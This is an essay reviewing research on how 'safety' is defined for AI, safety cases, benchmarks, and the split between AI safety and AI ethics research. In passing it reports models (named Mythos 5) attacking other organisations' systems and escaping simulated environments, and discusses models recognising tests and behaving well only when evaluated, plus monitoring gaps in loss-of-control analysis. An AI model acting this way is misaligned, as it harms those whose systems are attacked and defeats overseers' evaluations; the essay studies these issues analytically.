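*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the dominant definition in industry, which is that a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm in the setting where people use it. Engineers have traditionally taken "harm" to mean damage to human health, property or the environment.

Suppose a delivery robot works on a busy pavement. The *hazard*, or potential source of harm, is that the robot keeps moving when someone is in its way. The *severity* is a broken leg, and the *likelihood* is one such injury in 20,000 trips. If the city considers one injury in a million trips *acceptable*, the robot's risk is fifty times the limit. An emergency stop that fails 2% of the time would bring the risk down to the limit, since 1/20,000 × 0.02 = 1/1,000,000. In a warehouse that nobody enters, the same robot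 would be safe without the stop.

Industrial standards grade such protective devices by how often they fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reproduces the four-level scale. The emergency stop would reach the lowest level, which allows a device to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. The highest level allows at most 0.01%.

Arithmetic cannot determine what risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

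### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word later spread outward to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, and downward to milder ones, such as a single unintended act.

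Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" spread both outward and downward when people applied it to AI. It came to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk. It also extended from injury and trauma to less severe harms such as anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots.

They attribute this partly to the technology. A nuclear plant is a largely closed system whose failures engineers understand well. A chatbot can discuss anything with millions of people and adapt to each of them, so it can cause kinds of harm that older machines could not. But they also call the definition of safety political, because it affects which research gets funded and what governments regulate.

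They do not call the change progress or regress. A broader meaning encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with. It can also make the word cover too much. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun."

"Creep" describes the downward spread better than the arrival of existential risk. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, not just an earlier period with a later one. Yampolskiy already had self-improving machines in mind when he coined "AI safety engineering" in 2010, so existential risk did not have to creep into the phrase. Extinction is also an extreme case of harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli's better argument is that existential risk includes futures in which people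 survive but no longer control their own affairs, a possibility engineers did not traditionally have to consider.

The meaning of "safety" has also narrowed. One of their examples of its broadening is that the British institute included bias and discrimination, but Kyle excluded both in February 2025.

### When the intended purpose does harm

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) makes the stronger objection that alignment is the wrong kind of property to call safety. She uses a self-driving car to illustrate the distinction engineers make between what a system is supposed to do and the limits on the harm it may cause while doing it.

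| System requirement | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Get into the correct lane for an approaching turn | Do not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared |

A car that always reaches the correct lane meets the system requirement, even if it forces a motorcyclist to brake hard. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because it means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. She thinks that treating alignment as safety lets developers avoid looking for harm that the system's purpose itself causes. Suppose a company wants its delivery robots to wait on the pavement between jobs. If they do, and a man in a wheelchair has to go into the road to get past them, the robots are aligned with the company but unsafe for him.

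Christiano could accept this example, because he never claimed that an aligned system was harmless. Developers treat harmful intentions separately, as misuse. Some researchers define alignment by human values in general, which would probably rule out blocking the wheelchair. Khlaaf replies that even a well-meant specification can have effects nobody has explored, so someone still has to look for hazards.

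But she goes too far when she denies that alignment is any part of safety. "Touch only the systems named in the task" is a safety requirement, much like the rule about lane boundaries. Engineers can program a car to check the lane rule, but Anthropic could only remind Mythos 5 of its rule, and the reminder did not always work. Getting a learned system to respect its limits is an alignment problem, and whether it respects them affects the likelihood of harm.

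Safety engineers also disagree about which harms count. Khlaaf uses a language model that treats groups unequally as an example of a hazard, and rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. Fearnley and Habli put such injustice outside the traditional core of safety.

### Safety cases without an agreed limit

AI developers borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power, where Britain introduced it in 1965. Khlaaf and West object that the developers reversed its logic. Normally, society decides how much risk to tolerate, analysts turn that decision into a threshold, and the safety case shows that a system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to help set the target. Other proposals include an argument that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but do not define "large-scale catastrophe"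 precisely or give a probability.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap. It defines severe harm with figures but requires only that the company reduce the risk sufficiently. In practice, companies with a product to release decide how much danger the public should accept, a decision Starr thought experts in a democracy should not make.

Khlaaf and West's case against testing for dangerous capabilities has held up less well. In 2025 they called those capabilities speculative, but models have since broken into real companies' systems.

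*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that most safety cases for frontier models begin too late. Developers typically build the model, test it and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its flight tests. For an AI model, those decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design that performs better but hides its reasoning. OpenAI later proposed requiring safety documents before training can continue, which partly answers this objection.

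Feakins and colleagues also question whether only catastrophes should count. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides that.

British safety regulation requires the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner can stop when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. With existential risk, an infinitely severe harm seems to make even a tiny probability unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues hope the "reasonably practicable" principle can solve this problem, but it does not, because no cost is excessive if the harm really is infinite. Someone would have to give extinction a finite weight or set a maximum probability for it directly.

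The engineers' own method can also be difficult to apply to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, whereas developers keep retraining AI models and giving them new tools. Models can also gain abilities that nobody specified. A safety case may therefore be out of date within a month.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

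*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) looks for lessons in past disasters. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisations did not act. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker, but it did not tell pilots about important differences, and fatal crashes followed.

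Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, machines and incentives, while a score for alignment or robustness describes only one component. An accident can happen even when every component works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing could be a particular problem with AI, because the machine may be so much faster than a person that the right order comes too late.

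The 2026 intrusions partly fit this account. AISI relied on its experience with earlier models much as Boeing relied on the tanker. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, and the evidence is against them on this point. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in far more runs than two newer models. The organisation and the test were the same, so the difference came from the models.

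In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried engineering methods on a coding agent that works inside the company that built it. They used public documents to describe a generic AI company, then looked for ways its staff could become unable to stop or reverse the agent's changes in time.

The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls. They named someone who could expand the agent's deployment, but did not say who could pause, restrict or reduce it, or who had to report incidents. Monitoring could lag 30 minutes behind the agent's actions, and a fast emergency stop such as OpenAI's helps only after someone notices a problem.

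Tests of the model alone would miss these problems. The companies may have solved them internally, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts might have found different hazards. The researchers also had to reject several older methods. Fault trees trace an accident back to parts that failed, but people may lose control gradually without any part failing. The researchers also could not calculate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, because none has ever happened.

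Engineering concepts can improve tests of models as well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for risks their designers already knew about, and 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. The researchers propose adjusting the results for how often people make each kind of request:

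estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, a subject that accounts for about 0.05% of real requests. It refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism, which account for 0.79% of real requests. For every 100,000 real requests, the formula gives about one answered request on self-harm and about 150 on violence and extremism. The paper's figure for violence is several times higher and does not follow from its formula. To turn these frequencies into risks, a developer would also have to estimate how much harm each answer does.

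### Continuity in the older literature

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, answer the charge that AI safety has abandoned engineering. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened them all and kept 383, some of which addressed several risks.

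| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| Wrongly specified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
| Changing conditions | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, including that of hypothetical superintelligent systems | 20 |

Much of this resembles reliability engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety naturally extends older safety practice and covers more than existential risk.

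The counts show that many researchers shared the engineers' concerns, but a search for "robust" was bound to find papers on robustness. The search also ended before the rapid growth that Silva and Oduro found in 2024 and 2025. The review left out papers that applied only to one narrow use, although safety engineers insist that a system can be safe only for a particular use. Only seven of the 383 papers tested a system in the real world, so the research had more in common with engineering in its subjects than in its methods.

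### Systems that behave well for the inspector

An AI model may behave better because it recognises a test, whereas a bridge is no stronger during an inspection. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows why this matters with a deliberately naive safety case that ignores this possibility. The case assumes that a model is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that a misaligned model would misbehave at random on 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall from 1:1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰:1, or less than 1 in 20,000.

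This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If a misaligned model recognised every test and behaved well during it, passing would be no evidence and the odds would stay even. If it recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 100 would provide evidence, and there would still be a 27% chance that the model was misaligned.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that developers traditionally change a system between rounds of testing, whereas an agent can keep trying new approaches within a single run. The agent may find a way out of a simulated environment, as OpenAI's models did.

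Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) overstate the case in *What Is AI Safety?* when they write that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Security engineers have always faced opponents who adapt, and Khlaaf would count those opponents' attacks as hazards. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that follow safety rules only for show. But the failure rate of an emergency stop is useful because the device cannot detect when someone is measuring it, and traditional safety engineering has no equivalent figure for a machine that might be able to.

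### Safe research and safe products

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They oppose making it a branch of engineering, because this would exclude theoretical work such as Bostrom's. They also oppose limiting it to catastrophes, because this would exclude work on bias and privacy.

Their definition is about research, while the engineers' definition is about systems, so people can accept both. A philosopher can work on AI safety without making any product safe, and a company can fund a lot of safety research and still release a product with unacceptable risks. The critics cannot claim the phrase "AI safety" for engineering, since many of its early users meant something else. They have a much better claim to "safety case", because regulators and engineers have long used that term for an argument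 that risk is acceptably low. There is no agreed acceptable level of risk for frontier models.

The engineers' methods work best when people can define where and how a system will operate. Khlaaf recommends assessing AI within such limits. For example, approval for a self-driving car on motorways in clear weather would not cover city streets in snow. Such an assessment would have helped with Michigan's fraud detector, which performed one task. It helps less with a capable agent, which may leave the setting its developers assessed, as the models did in the 2026 hacking tests.

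Developers therefore also need experiments on how a model behaves when its circumstances change. Anthropic's replays of the intrusions were such experiments. They show how likely an attack is under stated conditions, which a safety case needs, but someone outside the company would still have to decide what likelihood to accept.

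## Why work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk separated

Deciding how much harm is acceptable also means deciding who may suffer it. Researchers in AI ethics, who study unfairness, loss of privacy and other harms of AI systems in use, have worked on that question for years. They could help safety researchers, and the two groups already share many methods. But they seldom write papers together, and most papers in each field hardly discuss the other.

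### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations in safety and ethics research stayed within one field. This share of co-author links between researchers in the same field is a measure of *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were not really about either subject, which left 6,442 papers.

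Their figures imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have been within a single field.

The labels probably exaggerate this gap, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by counting keywords. Their safety list includes "jailbreaking" and "explainability", and their ethics list includes "racial bias" and "transparency". A paper that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and a paper that matched both counted as mixed. A study of whether a hiring program's explanations help the people it rejects would count as pure safety if its abstract contained "explainability" and nothing from the ethics list.

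In a test on 225 papers sorted by hand, the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers but also 56% of the others. The language model removed many of these false matches, but a paper's field still depended on the keywords.

The labels also build some homophily into the result. The study labeled authors by their papers, so someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have a joint paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because two such groups would have no collaborations with each other. The published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation assigned every mixed author to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

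People who write a paper together share its keywords, so they tend to get the same label whatever they would call themselves. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this connection and so cannot correct for it. Labelling each author by their other papers would be fairer and would give a lower figure, though probably still above half.

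The paper's abstract also reports that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With shuffled labels, the figure was 86.4%. A few prolific people connect nearly everyone in this network, so the concentration is weak evidence that unusually few people connect safety and ethics.

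Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within the same distance, so AI ethics is not a single close-knit community. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) likewise describes the public debate as one among many factions rather than two sides.

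### Who discusses whom

Researchers can also engage with another field by reading and responding to its work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are everything presented since 2018 at two conferences that began that year, AIES and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The safety papers come from an earlier literature review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and some are unpublished.

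A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

| Type of paper | Discusses the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
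| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Nineteen papers are missing because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could not obtain their full text. The researchers checked 272 of the model's decisions themselves. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for engagement and from 0.38 to 0.62 for integration after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. This later agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement. The main result could still hold despite many errors, since more than 90% of the papers would be disengaged even if the model had missed half of those that engage with the other field.

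It is less clear what the 95.4% figure means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but a low score can occur without any refusal, since someone who proves a theorem about fairness has no particular reason to mention loss of control. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields, such as machine translation and speech recognition, discuss each other.

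Among the remaining papers, ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational ones, while safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers and 48 of the 72 in which the concerns merely coexist. Safety papers also mention the other field more often, but this is weak evidence that safety researchers are more open, because mentioning fairness in a paragraph about related work takes little effort and most of the papers that did so still counted as disengaged.

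Papers that bridge the two fields are most often about values. About 31% of them discuss moral reasoning and 25% discuss learning a reward, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers for each. A typical bridging paper uses a safety method, such as a reward model, to examine whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers discuss the same subjects, but often argue that a single target cannot represent values on which people disagree.

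None of the 59 bridging papers is about robustness to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers are. Robustness is less obviously a question for both fields than whose values a chatbot learns, because it looks like plain engineering. But both fields already study what happens when data changes. Suppose a delivery robot becomes worse at detecting people in winter. A safety researcher measuring how many more people it hits would need the same tests, on the same pavements, as an ethics researcher checking whether wheelchair users account for most of the increase.

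### Shared methods, different uses

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the risks and remedies each field studies. The two fields share more techniques than the small number of papers bridging them suggests, though they often use these techniques for different purposes.

| Method | Typical use in ethics | Typical use in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Telling a person why a program rejected her and what she could change | Finding the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour in order to monitor or control it |
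| Auditing | Detecting bias and documenting data and models | Assessing risks, building safety cases and tracing suppliers |
| Red-teaming | Provoking harm to users, for example in health care | Provoking jailbreaks or harmful actions by agents |
| Unlearning | Asking whether a model can really forget, and whether this protects privacy | Removing knowledge or abilities that a model should not have |
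| Participation | Having affected people help decide what a system should do | Almost absent |

Ethics and safety researchers use many of the same methods to explain AI models. Both use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced an output, and autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. An ethics researcher may use an autoencoder to find bias in how a model represents people, while a safety researcher may use it to find the concepts a model has learned. Safety researchers also trace circuits inside language models, a technique that ethics researchers have not widely adopted.

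However, the two fields can use the same tool without working together. Only two of the 59 bridging papers, those that engage with the other field, contribute transparency or explanation methods, a much smaller share than among disengaged papers. Bridging papers often mention opaque decisions as a danger but leave the technical remedy to others. They also name discrimination as a harm more often than other papers do, but contribute fairness methods less often.

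Some of these boundaries are uncertain. One example is unlearning, which means making a trained model forget part of its training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it as exclusive to safety in one place and as shared with ethics in another. The second description is better, because their set of ethics papers includes one from AIES about whether unlearning works as its supporters hope.

Participation is the exception. Both fields use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which involves people, but the labellers usually follow a company's instructions. In participatory design, people who will live with a system can challenge the instructions. For example, a wheelchair user could object to delivery robots waiting on the pavement.

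Differences in method therefore did not separate the fields, except perhaps in this case. Most of the shared techniques would work on both biased and dangerous models, so the causes must be differences in what researchers count as evidence, who pays them, what they value, or what they believe about AI systems.

### Standards of evidence

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety researchers distrust the interviews and surveys common in ethics, and whether ethics researchers distrust benchmarks. It surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17 of them. The respondents rated the usefulness of studies with and without human subjects for four dangers, including biased decisions and human extinction.

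Technical researchers valued human studies less than sociotechnical researchers did, who study AI systems together with the people around them. In a statistical model of the ratings, when a danger was both serious and current, sociotechnical researchers preferred human studies by 0.74 points and technical researchers by 0.42. When a serious danger was in the future, both groups' preferences were 0.33 points weaker, which left technical researchers with almost no preference (0.09 points). This makes sense, because researchers cannot interview people about harm they have not yet experienced.

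The disagreement is real but too small to explain the separation on its own. Every group wanted to do more human research than it did. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time (2.6) and money (2.3) as bigger obstacles than doubts about whether such research was useful or robust (1.2). One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of people working with AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. A young researcher with a limited budget may choose benchmarks even if they don't object to interviews.

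Career pressures add to the separation. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Another student, whose adviser wanted higher benchmark scores, planned to include social questions in what would still look like an ordinary AI thesis.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI's joint conference, so their respondents were probably more sympathetic to each other than most researchers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar shared concern in their much wider collection of papers. Among the papers that engage with the other field, about three-quarters from each side discuss what a safety evaluation can establish. Ethics researchers complain that benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers worry that a probe for truthfulness inside a model may only be detecting negation.

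### Venues, funders and employers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies how one community produces and spreads its ideas. It describes an imaginary undergraduate who reads *Superintelligence* with a student group, joins an online forum, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers on the forum in her spare time. According to the paper, many real careers resemble hers.

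"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024) examines four activities that hold together the community working on catastrophic risk: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop, for example, offered $100,000 in prizes. These activities let people learn, find work and earn respect without going through the departments and conferences where ethics researchers meet.

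Much of the money that made this possible came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Non-profit laboratories depended on these donors because government agencies showed little interest in alignment. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder.

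Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years also have reason to avoid ordinary academic publishing because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers post their work on the forum LessWrong instead. According to Krueger, they also say they don't write conference papers because everyone they want to talk to already works with them. This is efficient, but it leaves little chance of hearing from outside specialists, such as experts in discrimination law. Language technology researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent methods their field already had.

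Employers also affect what researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications in papers. He said the process influenced which projects people were willing to start. Such a review could discourage a paper about a chatbot's racial bias as easily as one about its ability to deceive, so it cannot explain the separation by itself. But it helps explain why some ethics researchers distrust safety work from companies.

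Separate conferences do not fully explain the split either. In Roytburg and Miller's data, AIES and FAccT account for only 1,349 papers, so more than half of the 2,959 pure ethics papers appeared at larger conferences that also published safety research. People in both fields could have met there, though presenting at a conference with thousands of papers does not guarantee it.

The funding explanation leaves open whether donors created a separate community or funded an existing one whose fears they shared. The collapse of one donor offers a rough test. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which closed the same year when his exchange went bankrupt. The community carried on, and Silva and Oduro counted many more safety papers in the following years. It evidently did not depend on that fund, though other donors remained.

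A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a safety grant with those who narrowly missed one. If funding causes the separation, those who won should go on to write fewer papers with ethics researchers than those who missed out. Ahmed and colleagues could not make this comparison because they studied only the safety community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that nobody has studied AI ethics in the same way.

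### Moral outlook

Some critics think the separation goes back to what AI safety's founders valued. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres wanted to explain how building artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal of the AI industry, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

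Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal of building general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement pursuing this goal, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On this view, the movement's values help explain why harm to marginalised groups gets less attention than human extinction. An ethics researcher who accepts the argument has a strong reason not to collaborate with the movement's members.

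Ahmed and colleagues also treat effective altruism and longtermism as foundations of AI safety. This history matters, but the origin of a worry cannot show whether it is correct. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded Mythos 5 attacking strangers' systems, and those records would be the same evidence no matter who had first predicted such behaviour. A person can also fear extinction without valuing the far future, because extinction would kill everyone alive now.

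Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reply that treating all safety researchers as committed longtermists is an oversimplification, and they warn against attributing malign intent to the field's founders. They also criticize safety researchers who dismiss critics as denying that AI is capable. They don't measure how common either attitude is, though, and there are too few confrontational papers to tell.

In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how severe the four dangers were. The only significant difference was that governance researchers thought the dangers were closer in time. This is some evidence against a large difference in values between safety and ethics researchers, since such a difference should lead them to disagree about which dangers are serious. But the survey grouped people by discipline rather than by whether they worked in safety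 or ethics, and it drew on a friendly sample, so it cannot rule out a deep moral divide between the most committed people on each side.

Gebru and Torres's practical advice is less divisive than their historical account. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols, rather than on a system meant to do everything. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, gives much the same advice. Yudkowsky, whose writings helped found the movement that Gebru and Torres criticise, also wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, because he thinks it would kill everyone.

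### Whether the systems work

People who think AI products mostly fail have little reason to study what happens when AI becomes too powerful. Raji and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite them as an example of confrontation. If disagreement about whether AI products work had been the main cause of the separation, the fields should have moved closer as models improved.

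There are some signs that the gap has narrowed. Ethics papers now deal with jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and AAAI's alignment track has added sycophancy and emotional reliance. But Roytburg and Miller combined six years of collaborations in one network, so their main figure cannot show a change over time. Measuring homophily separately for each year could easily test this.

Disagreement about how capable AI is probably made early relations worse, and better models have resolved part of it. But this disagreement can't explain why people who agree that AI is capable still work in separate fields. Institutions explain this better, because researchers' training, grants and colleagues can keep them in one field after the original argument has faded. Moral outlook probably had more influence on which field people entered. The evidence for these judgments is uneven, since nobody has followed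 the same researchers through their careers.

### The distraction argument

Many ethics researchers object more directly that work on catastrophic risk takes attention, money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Experts raised a similar worry before ChatGPT, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, where they said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from more pressing issues. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from 2024, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

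Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the result.

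Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones, though they rated the impact of both about equally.

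One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. However, half of the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third experiment does not rule out an effect in Britain.

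The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after a single exposure, whereas the critics often worry about years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people say they were very concerned about every risk. Hoes and Gilardi did not study decisions that force people to choose between risks, such as how a foundation spends a fixed budget, what a minister covers in a single bill, or which thesis topic a student picks.

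Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The evidence on whether the two kinds of work competed for resources is thin and mixed. In Silva and Oduro's count, the number of ethics papers kept pace with the growth of the conferences, so safety research did not simply replace ethics research. But Britain's institute dropped bias from its work and kept loss of control, though probably for political reasons.

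The distraction argument also depends on what donors would have done otherwise. A donor who gives money to prevent extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than auditing hiring software. Talent is probably easier to divert than money, because a computer science student who cares about the effects of AI could plausibly join either field, and one of them can offer more jobs. Surveys of students who chose between the two fields would test the argument better than another experiment with headlines.

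### Common ground and reasons for distance

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety research would put both fields under one name, but it would not give them joint grants or projects. Roytburg and Miller therefore propose changes to how people work: conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, mixed review panels, and shared benchmarks. For example, a chatbot might pass a shared benchmark only if it resisted jailbreaks and treated different groups fairly. Roytburg and Miller also propose using interpretability to audit systems for bias, and participatory methods to decide which human values scalable oversight should serve.

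Such projects can fail even when everyone is willing. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that they valued IASEAI's conference, but one thought its attempts to bring people together "didn't quite work this year". Another said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human subjects to make a study look valid. A fairness section in a benchmark could be superficial in the same way.

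Ethics researchers have reason to be wary of a merger, partly because of the difference in funding. If one side pays for the joint conference and supplies most of the reviewers, its questions are likely to get priority. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working together on particular problems but do not argue for uniting the communities or their philosophies. They accept that separate groups can pursue ideas that a compromise would weaken, and that open confrontation can reveal whose evidence a field takes seriously.

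Sometimes the two sides want incompatible things. A safety researcher may oppose releasing a powerful model's weights because nobody can recall them once criminals have a copy. An ethics researcher may support the release because it prevents a few companies from setting the price and terms of access. Better communication will not remove that conflict, though joint work could establish how much a given release would help criminals and how much it would help everyone else.

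Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify several problems that neither field can easily solve alone. One is how large numbers of AI systems behave together, since systems built from the same components may share a fault. Only six of the bridging papers, meaning papers in one field that engage with the other, discuss such collective dangers. Another problem is how to give the public real authority over companies that are racing each other. About a third of the bridging papers by safety researchers discuss public oversight, but only one of the 21 by ethics researchers does, even though ethics researchers have long been interested in auditing.

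The most practical of their proposals is to study how safeguards interfere with each other. Xu and colleagues found that detoxification can make a model worse for the people it was meant to protect. Other researchers have proved that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone. Suppose a stricter filter blocks more requests for help with weapons, but also blocks more harmless messages from speakers of one dialect. Today, a safety researcher can publish the first result and an ethics researcher the second, and neither has to say whether a company should use the filter.
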